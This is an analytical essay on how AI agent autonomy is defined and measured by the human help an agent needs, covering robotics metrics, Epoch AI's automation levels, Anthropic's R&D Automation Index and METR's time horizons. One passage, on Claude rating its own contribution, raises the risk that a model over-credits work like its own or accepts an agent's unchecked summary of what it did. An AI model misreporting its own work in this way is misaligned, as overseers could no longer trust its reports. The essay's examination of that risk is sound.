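# Defining and measuring AI agent autonomy by the degree of human assistance

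## What autonomy, help and control mean for an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses and takes actions to pursue a goal. Most systems now called agents combine a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, with tools for searching the web, running code, sending messages or changing files. Most definitions of such agents mention autonomy, which most writers explain as the degree to which an agent works without human help.

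The word "autonomy" has an older and wider sense. It comes from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law, and means living under one's own laws. The rest of the discussion depends on whether working without help amounts to governing oneself. With one machine and one operator, it is easy to treat the two as the same. The difference matters once an agent hands parts of its work to other agents, because a task may then involve a lot of help, very little of it from humans.

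### The terms

A principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose behalf an agent acts. A traveller who asks an agent to book a trip is that agent's principal. If the agent delegates the hotel search to a second agent, it becomes the second agent's principal, and the second agent is its subagent.

Human assistance means anything a person contributes during a task, whether work, information, correction or approval. The traveller assists by typing in a passport number, pointing out that the agent has picked the wrong airport, or approving a fare. The definition excludes what people did before the task. OECD's *What is AI?* notes that people can supervise a system at any stage of its life, from design and data collection to daily operation, but a measure that counted all those people's work towards every booking would put every agent near the bottom of the scale.

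An intervention is an act by another party, not necessarily a person, that changes what an agent does, believes or aims at. For example, a subagent that returns a wrong hotel price intervenes because it changes what the agent that receives it believes. A traveller who checks the itinerary, finds it correct and leaves it unchanged has assisted the agent without intervening.

Oversight is the ability to see what an agent does and to stop or redirect it, whether or not anyone uses that ability. A travel manager who can watch every booking and cancel any of them has oversight even on a day when she cancels nothing and the log of interventions is empty.

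### Automation and autonomy

A machine can work without human help and still have little autonomy. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, a paper on systems of several robots, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz describe the usual contrast between automation and autonomy. Automation, roughly, means carrying out a fixed pattern of actions without human intervention, whether or not the actions have the desired effect. Their example is a toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time, even though some kinds burn more easily. A toaster that sensed the right level of browning would be a step closer to autonomy, which on this view is the ability to take account of changes in the surroundings and act on them.

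The contrast is a matter of degree, and a machine can move along the scale in the middle of a job. A clothes dryer with a moisture sensor adapts its heat to the load until somebody overrides it with a fixed setting. An autopilot holds the glide path but disengages if bad weather means it can no longer do so reliably.

Neither the automatic toaster nor the autonomous one needs human help once the lever is down, so the absence of human intervention cannot distinguish them. A definition based only on that absence counts both as autonomous. Goodrich and his co-authors quote another definition of automation, as the full or partial replacement of a function that a human operator used to carry out. Measuring autonomy by the human work that a system makes unnecessary comes close to measuring automation in that sense. Such a measure may be what someone wants, but it describes how work is divided between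 people and the machine, and leaves open how the machine does its part.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, disputed the idea that autonomy is a single quantity that a machine can have more or less of. They pointed out that the word has two senses in everyday speech. One is self-sufficiency, as when the French call a person who can live independently *autonome*. For an agent, this means being able to complete a task without help. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control over what to pursue and how. An autonomous region has this freedom, even though it may import all its food and electricity.

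Needing no help and being free from control are separate properties, and an agent can have either without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have cost so much. The engineers' hours would have counted as a great deal of human assistance, but they reflected NASA's caution rather than the rovers' abilities. Similarly, a courier who never needs directions may still change destination whenever the dispatcher tells him to.

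Conversely, someone can need a lot of help and still be autonomous. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) surveys how different disciplines use the concept, and includes a relational view from feminist thought in which people can exercise autonomy by delegating tasks to those who can carry out their decisions. For example, a woman who can no longer shop, cook or drive still runs her own life if she decides what she will eat and whom she will visit, and has others arrange it. An agent might similarly settle every question about a project itself while relying on people for nearly all of the labour, yet a measure that counts human help would put its autonomy near zero.

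Bradshaw and his co-authors drew self-sufficiency and self-directedness as the axes of a chart. A machine that is low on both is a burden to its operators. High self-sufficiency with low self-directedness leads to under-reliance, as with the rovers. Low self-sufficiency with high self-directedness leads to over-trust, where people let a machine act on its own in a situation beyond its abilities. A machine that is high on both avoids these problems, but the people who work with it may no longer understand what it is doing.

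They classify under self-sufficiency a proposal by Michael Luck and his colleagues that an agent is autonomous if it generates its own goals, though this looks much more like self-directedness. The distinction still holds, but the example shows how easily even careful writers shift from one sense to the other.

Both properties are also relative to a task. Bradshaw and colleagues remark that a thermostat has them to an admirable degree as long as it only has to do its own limited job, but a household model would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They put a Navy SEAL at the other end of the range. Most people would call him highly autonomous, but he depends on his team for work that no single person can do, and the team depends on the wider Navy mission. They conclude that, strictly speaking, no machine or person is autonomous, though one could equally conclude that autonomy doesn't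 require doing everything alone.

### "Without human intervention"

Most definitions in use mention neither distinction and refer only to human involvement. The idea of defining autonomy by the absence of intervention goes back at least to agent research in the 1990s. Barber and Martin, whose definition Goodrich and colleagues quote, ruled out intervention by any other agent, human or not, but only in decision-making. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the predominant definition among human-robot interaction researchers is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator.

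Policy bodies and industry follow this pattern. The OECD describes an AI system's autonomy as the degree to which it can learn or act "without human involvement" once people have delegated autonomy to it. In *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. They credit the idea to the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026).

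*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how the law is coping with AI agents, defines them as systems that work "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", drawing on sources that include Google Cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI. The programmers' website Stack Overflow used nearly the same words in a survey that drew more than 49,000 responses, according to the trade publication PPC Land in *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. About half of the respondents used agents at work or planned to.

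These wordings differ more than they appear to. Supervision is a form of oversight, and it can occur without intervention, as when an operator watches a robot all day without touching it. Detailed instructions at the outset are guidance, so they count against an agent's autonomy under Lassiter and Bent's wording. They may not count against it under the wording of *Mind the Gap*, which applies only after somebody has set the objectives.

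Companies' definitions of an agent also differ in the kind of autonomy they emphasise. Of the definitions Lassiter and Bent quote, OpenAI's describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which leans towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic's describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and keep control over how they accomplish a task, which leans towards self-directedness.

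All the definitions of autonomy except Barber and Martin's count only humans as helpers. This matters more now than it did when the typical case was one robot and one operator. In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, "agentic AI" generally refers to systems of several coordinated agents that break a task down, delegate the parts and function with minimal human supervision. Under the human-only definitions, how much the agents in such a system rely on one another does not affect its degree of autonomy.

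### Why people want a measure

The oldest reason to measure autonomy by human assistance is to see how much labour a machine saves. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that automation began with the aim of giving tedious, dirty and dangerous work to machines that could do it better, faster or more cheaply. They add that salaries are the largest part of the cost of running systems that combine people and machines. The US Navy founded a programme on the belief that more autonomous machinery would let it crew large ships with fewer sailors. An employer or economist interested in such savings needs to count the human work that remains. Simply subtracting the automated tasks from the original job can give the wrong answer, because automating one part of a job changes the rest, and somebody now has to coordinate with the machine.

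People who decide how to oversee an agent want to know how far it can go, and how much damage it can do, before anyone would notice and be able to stop it. If an agent finished its last hundred tasks without help, that is some evidence that it is competent, but no evidence that a person could stop it during the next task.

Bradshaw and his co-authors hold that only people are responsible for the consequences of what a machine does, and that only people decide what authority to delegate to it. The OECD likewise leaves ultimate responsibility with humans. If they are right, a measure of autonomy cannot shift blame to the agent, though it might help to identify the person responsible. PPC Land describes an agent that spends an advertising budget, places a bid or selects an audience without anyone reviewing each decision. To decide who is responsible for the spending, one would want to know who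 allowed it and under what mandate (a revocable authorisation to act on a principal's behalf), which cannot be learned from the number of minutes people spent helping the agent.

### A software release

An invented case lets us compare different accounts of autonomy on the same facts. A company wants to release a new version of a program and gives the job to a coordinating agent. That agent makes the plan, then assigns the code to a coding subagent and the tests to a testing subagent. A person reviews the result and approves the release.

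A skilled person would need 100 minutes to do the whole job by hand, though the agents may take more or less time. The 100 minutes divide as follows.

| Step | Who does it | Minutes of skilled human work |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the release | Coordinating agent | 10 |
| Writing the code | Coding agent | 50 |
| Testing the code | Testing agent | 25 |
| Reviewing the result | A person | 10 |
| Approving the release | The same person | 5 |

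The review and the approval are both human assistance. Until the person approves, the new version does not go out.

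## Autonomy as the share of work done without human help

To turn "without human help" into a number, one can divide the human part of a job by the whole job and subtract the result from one:

A = 1 − (human work / total work)

The result, A, is the share of work done without human help. It is 1 when people contribute nothing and 0 when they do everything. Employers can use it to see how much labour remains for people, and anyone who keeps a timesheet can calculate it. But the formula is incomplete, because "work" has no natural unit and A depends heavily on the unit chosen.

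In the software release, agents plan, code and test, and a person reviews and approves. If we measure the work in minutes of skilled human labor, the person contributes 15 out of 100, so A = 1 − 15/100 = 85%. Handing the review to another agent would raise A to 95%. If we count stages instead, the person does two of the five, and A is 60%. If we count only the decision to release, the person does all of the work, and A is 0%.

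These figures are all valid, but "85% autonomous" means very little without its unit, because the most useful figure depends on the question. A manager deciding how many reviewers to hire should use the minutes. An engineer redesigning the process may care more about the stages. A security officer who wants to know whether faulty code can reach customers before anyone has looked at it should use the figure of zero.

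Measuring work in minutes still requires choosing between the time the agents take and the time a skilled person would need. The 85 minutes for the agents' part are a skilled person's time. If the agents finish it in 10 minutes, the release takes 25 minutes of clock time, including the person's 15, and A is 40%. Agents working at human speed would have scored 85%. Measured by clock time, agents would therefore become less autonomous as they got faster, which isn't what anyone means by autonomy. Using a skilled person's time avoids this problem, but somebody has to estimate it for work that no person did.

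The human part of the fraction also depends on who does the work. If a cautious reviewer spends 30 minutes on the result instead of 10, human work rises to 35 minutes, the total rises to 120, and A falls to 71%, even though the agents have done exactly the same things. As with the Mars rovers, the apparent autonomy of the machine partly reflects how cautious its owner is.

### Attention demand and fan-out

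Roboticists had a practical reason to measure human help: they wanted to know how many robots one operator could run. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, the latter also a co-author of *Autonomy Reconsidered*, proposed a set of measures for this. They started from the time an operator can neglect a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the time she must then spend interacting with it to get it going again. Robot attention demand is the fraction of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

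attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If five minutes of instruction keep a robot usefully busy for the next 45, its attention demand is 5/50, or 10%. Fan-out is the inverse, 1/0.1 = 10, which is the number of such robots one operator could keep busy. The operator spends five minutes instructing the first robot, then 45 minutes instructing the other nine, and finishes just as the first robot needs instruction again.

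One minus the attention demand gives the share of work done without human help, measured in clock time. Olsen and Goodrich added the condition that neglect time counts only while the robot performs acceptably. A robot that drives in circles for 45 minutes without help therefore accumulates no neglect time.

The fan-out of ten is an upper limit because it assumes that the robots need attention one at a time and that the operator can switch between them without having to work out what the next one has been doing. In practice, two robots may get stuck at once, and one has to wait. If the operator also needs three minutes to catch up at each switch, the attention demand becomes 8/53 and fan-out drops to about 6.6. Later researchers added waiting time to the formula to account for such delays. Neglect time also depends on the robot's surroundings, since a robot that can roam an empty car park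 for an hour may need help every minute in a crowded corridor.

A higher fan-out does not necessarily mean higher productivity. If the release agents work at human speed, attention demand is 15% and one person could manage between six and seven releases at once. If the agents do their part in 10 minutes, attention demand rises to 60% and she can manage fewer than two at once. In both cases she completes at most four releases an hour, because each one takes 15 minutes of her time.

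### Human independence in the ALFUS framework

The share of operator time does not reflect how difficult the job was, so a vehicle that crosses an empty field alone would score as well as one that crosses a city alone. In the 2000s, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this with the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, which has three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental difficulty.

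To score a vehicle, evaluators break its mission into tasks and subtasks. They rate each subtask on several metrics, using a scale up to 10, and combine the ratings into a mission score with weighted averages. The metrics for human independence include the fraction of time an operator spends interacting with the vehicle, whether the operator or the vehicle starts the interaction, and the operator's workload. The human-independence axis runs from pure remote control at the bottom to almost no interaction at the top.

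The three axes keep a simple machine in a simple setting from outranking a sophisticated one that occasionally needs help. However, the problem of units remains as a problem of how to weight the stages. If each of the agents' stages in the release scores 10 and each of the person's stages scores 0, the release scores 8.5 when the stages are weighted by minutes and 6 when all five are weighted equally.

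Other attempts at a standard also came from NIST. In *Standardizing Measurements of Autonomy in the Artificially Intelligent*, Hudson and Reeker (2007) wanted a classification that scientists everywhere could apply. They began from how much control a system has over its own actions, which is closer to self-directedness than to a measure of how much time an operator spends working.

### Epoch AI's automation levels

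The most detailed recent attempts to measure the share of work done without human help concern AI research itself. Many forecasters expect AI progress to speed up greatly once AI systems can do this research without people, so they want to know how close that is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, proposes measuring this in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by listing the tasks that make up AI research and rating how far current AI automates each one.

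Epoch AI modelled its list of AI research tasks on O\*NET, a database economists use to study automation, which describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET's entries are too broad for this purpose. The first task listed for the occupation closest to AI researcher is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for instance, splits into monitoring training runs, keeping large hardware clusters healthy, and keeping models available to their users, and each of these splits further into tasks.

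Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. Anthropic, which later adopted the scale, calls the ratings automation levels, AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the task |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The task, in the same way as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
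| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the calls and join the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The scale combines how much of the work the AI does with how closely people direct it. An AI that does more of the work usually gets less direction, but an agent that did nearly all the work under minute-by-minute instruction would fit AL4 by the amount of work and AL3 by the closeness of direction. Epoch AI rated the tasks by its own judgement, calls the ratings quite subjective, and invites others to find better methods.

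A rating also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. As a single task, the software release is at AL4, because the agents do most of it from a high-level request and a person approves the result. If each stage is rated separately, planning, coding and testing could count as AL5 because they involve no human work, while review and approval are at AL0. The same release would then be 85% AL5 instead of entirely AL4. Epoch AI's rule is to split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times, which seems a good reason to rate reviewing separately from coding.

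### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It gives figures on the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The R&D Automation Index measures the first of these.

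The index is based on records of what people and agents did. Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It rated R&D tasks on Epoch AI's scale and calculated the share of work at each level. The share at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. These figures imply that more than 64% of the work was at exactly AL3 and less than 10% was at AL2 or below.

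The 26% is the share of the work that belongs to tasks Claude leads. Claude's share of all the work may be higher, since it also does large chunks of the tasks at AL3. Calculating that share requires knowing how much of a task the AI does at each level, which the scale describes only in phrases such as "most of the task". Two sets of invented percentages, both consistent with the published results, show how much the answer could vary. With 26% of the work at AL4 and 64% at AL3, if AI does 60% of the work on an AL4 task, 30% on an AL3 task and none below that, its share of the whole is about 35%. If it does 95% and 75% instead, its share is about 73%.

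No work reaches AL5, partly because that level is interpreted strictly. Epoch AI's top rating requires a task to run from end to end with little or no human involvement. AL5, as Mint describes it, would require an AI system to identify a problem, determine what work it calls for, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without people. An agent that completed every assignment without help would reach the top of Epoch AI's scale but not AL5, because someone else gave it the assignment. The stricter interpretation measures whether an agent can direct its own work as well as whether it can complete that work unaided. It may well be the better test of whether AI can build its own successor, but it also means that the absence of work at AL5 reveals less about how much unassisted work happens at lower levels.

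### Claude as rater

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude largely assessed its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

No group of people could read all the records of a large company every few months, and staff who rated their own work would be biased, so it is attractive to use a model as the rater. But a model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own, or accept an agent's confident summary of what it did without checking it. An agent leaves a written trace of almost everything it does, whereas a researcher may change the direction of a project in a conversation at lunch that nobody writes down. Even an impartial rater that saw only the documents would therefore miss some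 of the most important human contributions.

Anthropic could test for these risks by having researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks without knowing the model's ratings, then publishing how often the two sets of ratings agree and in which direction they differ. The line between AL3 and AL4 deserves the most attention because the headline figure depends on it.

### Weighting the tasks

Calculating a share of the work from task ratings also requires a weight for each task. One could weight all tasks equally, or by staff hours, cost, computing power, or importance to the result.

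A team might have ten tasks, nine of them routine and one to decide what kind of model to train next. If Claude leads the nine routine tasks, a simple count puts 90% of the work at AL4. If the decision takes up half of the team's hours, weighting by hours gives 50%. Someone who thinks the decision determines most of the value of the other nine tasks would put the share below 50%.

Automation changes staff hours, which seem the most natural way to weight tasks. OpenAI points out that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a larger share of researchers' effort. For example, a team might spend 50 hours a week on coding and 50 on choosing experiments, then spend all 100 on choosing experiments once agents take over the coding. None of the team's work is automated if tasks are weighted by current hours, but half is if they are weighted by the original hours. The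 second answer is closer to what happened, but it requires a record of how the team spent its time before it used agents.

### Work that exists because agents are cheap

The total amount of work in the formula can also grow without people doing any less, because they request more work when it costs almost nothing. OpenAI reports that its researchers have run more experiments per person throughout 2026, with a record in August, and that the rise correlates with wider use of its coding agent, Codex. Some of those experiments will be valuable, and others will be ones nobody would have paid a person to run.

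By this measure, an agent can become more autonomous by doing unnecessary work. Suppose the coding agent in the release example writes three extra versions of the program, each of which would take a skilled person 50 minutes, and throws them all away. The total rises from 100 minutes to 250 while the person's part stays at 15, so the human-free share goes from 85% to 94%, even though the customers get the same program and the reviewer does the same amount of work.

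Counting single decisions makes the effect extreme. Raj reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and that it analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. If Anthropic's staff had made a million decisions over the same period, the share of decisions made without human help would still be 99.9%, even though the company found that none of its R&D was fully autonomous.

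One remedy is to count only work that someone would have paid a human to do. This excludes discarded drafts, but it also excludes useful work that became worth doing only once it was cheap, such as testing a program against thousands of unlikely inputs. Whether to count such work depends on whether the aim is to measure how much human labour agents have replaced or how much of all current work they do.

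### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, in May. This figure is simpler than the index and has been more widely repeated. The Decoder gives over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included, so the choice of which code to count changes the figure by about ten percentage points.

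Besides writing code, engineers decide what to build, read other people's code, run experiments, find out why something failed and argue about priorities. In the release, coding makes up half of the 100 minutes. If an agent wrote 80% of the code and a person wrote the rest, the agent would have done 40 minutes' worth of work, or 40% of the job. This assumes that the person's share of the code was no harder than the agent's, but people may well keep the difficult code for themselves.

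The code figure also says little about how much faster the company moves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

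1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For coding in the release, p is 0.5. An agent that codes ten times faster than a person makes the whole release about 1.8 times faster, and even one that codes instantly would only double its speed, because the other 50 minutes of work remain.

### A rough share as evidence of a trend

A defender of the index could accept most of these objections and still want the figures. According to Business Today, Anthropic argues that outsiders could track changes if several laboratories regularly published comparable measurements. A consistent error would not hide those changes. For example, if Claude's ratings of the records always doubled the true figure, the ratio between the February and August figures would still be correct.

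I think this defence is strong on the direction of the change. To produce the whole rise, a biased rater would have had to mistakenly rate about a quarter of the company's R&D as AL4 in August, after placing almost none of it there in February. The merged-code figure, which comes from a different kind of record, also rose steeply, from low single digits before February 2025.

The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because the index counts only tasks that reach AL4. If every pupil in a class scores 49 and the pass mark is 50, two more marks each would raise the pass rate from zero to 100%. Many of Anthropic's tasks may have been close to AL4 in February, in which case a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work to that level. Publishing the full distribution across levels for each month would help, though it would not show movement within AL3.

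Keeping the method consistent is also harder than it sounds. If Anthropic uses each new Claude model as the rater, the rating standard changes along with the models being measured. Anthropic could avoid this by having one fixed model rate the old and new records together. The mix of work changes too. Statisticians handle a similar problem in measuring inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods each year, so that changes in shopping habits aren't counted as changes in prices. A fixed basket of research tasks with fixed weights would keep the coding agent's discarded drafts out of the total. But baskets become outdated, and Epoch AI expects this one to, because AI systems may have no use for tasks such as writing a memo to summarise key takeaways, and may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

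METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has provided an outside check, though it measured the speed of progress rather than the share of work. It studied internal data that Anthropic gave it over about 11 weeks, and interviewed staff. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. That supports the direction of the index, but the AL4 share grew more than 26-fold in six months, so a share of work converts poorly into speed.

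METR warned that the speed-up might be confined to tasks that are easy to grade. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, and he promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

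*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends collecting several measures with different weaknesses, including how researchers divide their time and how much of the R&D budget goes to capital rather than labour. Both would usefully complement the index. If Claude leads a growing part of the work, researchers should be spending fewer hours on the tasks it leads, and timesheets could show whether they are without relying on a model's ratings.

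## Autonomy as success with no help at all

Measuring autonomy by the share of the work an agent does gives the agent credit for any part of a job it completes. Someone who wants to hand over a job and leave for the weekend needs a stricter measure of whether the agent can finish it without any help.

"No help" can mean that an agent works unaided, with nobody helping it during the task, or that it is self-sufficient at the task, meaning it would succeed if nobody helped. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an agent to merge two customer lists. Ana tells hers that Bob Smith and Robert Smith, who share an address, are one customer. Her agent was about to work this out from their phone numbers and would have succeeded without her, so it is self-sufficient, at least for these lists, even though it didn't work unaided. Ben gives his agent no help, and it wrongly merges the records of several hundred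 different people who share a surname, so it worked unaided but isn't self-sufficient.

An agent that succeeds without help has shown that it could do the job that time. If somebody helped, no record of the job shows whether the agent would have succeeded alone.

Whether agents succeed without help also depends on whether the rules requiring that help are removed. In the software release, a person must review and approve the result. If she is absent and the rule remains, the new version never goes out. If the company also drops the rule, the release succeeds whenever the agents' code is good enough. The agents are equally able in both cases. Tests of self-sufficiency usually remove the rule along with the person, so they measure what agents are able to do without help, not what they are permitted to do.

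Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, builds self-sufficiency into his definition. A system is autonomous if it has the capacity to achieve a set of goals under a set of uncertainties by itself, without intervention from humans or other systems. He also gives a formula for the level of autonomy:

level of autonomy = measure of the goals achieved / measure of the interventions needed

Because the formula counts only needed interventions, Ana's midnight message would not lower her agent's measured autonomy. But the formula gives no finite value for a system that needs no intervention. It also assumes that a system that needs less intervention can cope with more uncertainty. Antsaklis's own example of an airport train makes this doubtful. The train needs little help because it runs on fixed rails with few surprises, yet it could not cope with the uncertainty that a car faces in city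 traffic.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of self-sufficiency is METR's time horizon. METR gives an agent a task, usually in software, along with the tools to do it, lets the agent work without help, and scores the result automatically. It rates each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80%.

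According to Anthropic, METR found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. An estimate for an even more capable model would therefore reflect the shortage of long tasks more than the model's ability. Anthropic's wording is also easy to misread, because the 16 hours are the time a person would need for the work, and the agent might take one hour or thirty.

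A 50% horizon sounds more impressive than it is to someone who needs reliable results. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a sceptical essay on AI that improves itself, gives the same model an 80% horizon of three hours. METR's curve has a simple form, in which the odds of success depend on the ratio of the 50% horizon, h, to the length of the task, t:

odds of success = (h/t)^k

The exponent k describes how steeply success falls off. If we treat 16 hours as exact, odds of 4 to 1 at three hours make k about 0.83. The same curve would then give a 95% horizon of about 27 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than four minutes. These last two figures are extrapolated well beyond what the tests can support, but they show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

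The curve predicts success about 87% of the time on a 100-minute task, the length of the software release. If releases resembled METR's tasks, roughly one in eight would fail, so the company would have good reason to keep paying for ten minutes of review.

### Autonomy as a capability boundary

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy in a similar way but object to rating tasks by human time, because people differ in ability. A task that takes a novice all day may take an expert an hour. They count the steps in the work instead:

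autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Here k is the number of steps in a task, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks with that many steps, and H is the success rate the user requires. If the user requires 80%, the agent's autonomy is the largest number of steps at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this a capability boundary. They point out that an agent may fully automate a narrow task, such as writing a standard sorting program, while only assisting with a broad one, such as preparing a lecture on algorithms.

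They counted steps by taking records of agents working on benchmarks and grouping low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into steps with a recognisable purpose. To check the scale, they had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels. The model rated the task with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, so the step count is a fair but far from exact guide to complexity.

Taking the maximum can hide failures on easier work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of two-step tasks, 70% of three-step tasks and 85% of four-step tasks would score 4 at a threshold of 80%, even though it is not reliable enough to do three-step tasks unsupervised. Such dips may well happen, since Wang and colleagues report that agents struggle to find information or coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. Requiring the agent to meet the threshold at every level up to its score would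 be safer.

They also treat each step within a longer run as a separate task. The agent begins each step with what it produced in the previous ones, so succeeding at that step does not show that it could have done the same thing from scratch. Outside computing, business and office work, few of the tasks have more than six steps, so a low score may reflect the lack of harder tests, as METR's figure does at the top of its range.

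The boundary is useful for deciding how to divide work. In one example, a user wants a program that learns by trial and error, with 80% reliability. The whole program is beyond the agent's boundary, so under the method it should be split into smaller parts. The combined system may still need no human help if a language model does the splitting, but if the user does it, the agent succeeds on each part because a person has already done some of the work.

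### Fulfilment and the grid world

Goodrich and colleagues keep the task fixed and ask how much of what a robot might do would complete it. They describe a task by the states the world can be in, which of them are starting states and which are goals, how one state leads to another, and a time limit. A trajectory is a sequence of states. The robot's behaviour potential is the set of all trajectories its program can produce within the time limit. Its success potential is the subset that passes through a goal. They define fulfilment as the ratio of the two:

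fulfilment = |success potential| / |behaviour potential|

The vertical bars stand for the size of a set. Fulfilment ranges from 0 for a robot that never reaches its goal to 1 for one that always does.

Goodrich and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot on a 17-by-17 grid, which has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right through narrow passages in a wall. At each step, its program chooses one of four directions. The robot moves that way with a fixed probability, called its movement reliability, and otherwise slips in one of the other three directions. The program earns 2 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for hitting a wall. A discount factor makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. They ran the simulation 50 times under each of two sets of conditions.

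| | Low fulfilment | High fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Movement reliability | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Time limit in steps | 40 | 60 |
| Runs that reached the goal | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The other two conditions also changed, so the whole difference can't be credited to better movement. The goal is at least 32 moves away. At that distance, a reward of 2 is worth about 1.94 at the start with a discount factor of 0.999, but only about 0.07 with a factor of 0.9. With the lower factor, the program therefore stays in the open rather than risk hitting a wall.

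The less reliable robot also had too little time. Whichever moves its program selected, at most six in ten would take it up or to the right, towards the goal. It needed at least 32 such moves but would make about 24 at best in its 40 steps, so even an excellent program would nearly always have failed.

Goodrich and colleagues explain fulfilment as the proportion of possible starting states from which the robot will succeed without help. The ratio measures this if every starting state leads to exactly one trajectory and all of them are included, but not in general. In the grid world, chance allows many trajectories from each square, and all 50 runs started from the same corner, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the robot would succeed from other squares. A robot that succeeded in half of all its runs might always succeed from half the squares, or succeed half the time from every square.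 Its owner could place it on a good square in the first case, but would have to stand by wherever it started in the second.

Counting trajectories doesn't work here either. Because the robot can slip in any direction at any step, it can produce the same sequences of moves at a reliability of 0.4 as at 0.9, though with very different probabilities. With equal time limits, a plain count would give the same fulfilment at both reliabilities. The paper also allows the sets to be measured by probability, and its 50 runs in effect do this by estimating the chance of success from one corner. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 94%.

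They also treat failing trajectories as a measure of how much help a robot needs. But one nudge through a passage might rescue a hundred failing trajectories, while a single failure elsewhere might require someone to steer the robot all the way. In some cases, such as their example of a ground robot dropped from an aeroplane, no amount of help would be enough. Fulfilment is better understood as a success rate without help, which measures how often the robot fails but not how much help it would need to succeed.

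A stricter rule for ranking robots by capability counts one robot as more autonomous than another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one more. In a test of three programs on the same 50 sequences of random slips, the weakest reached the goal only twice. Both of the others failed in one of those two trials, so neither ranks above it. The rule accounts for differences in what each robot can do, but one lucky run can keep a robot with a much higher success rate from ranking above a weaker one.

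### Results with and without help

Benchmarks deliberately exclude the help that people can give agents at any time in real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) examined tasks that OpenAI's researchers had given to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

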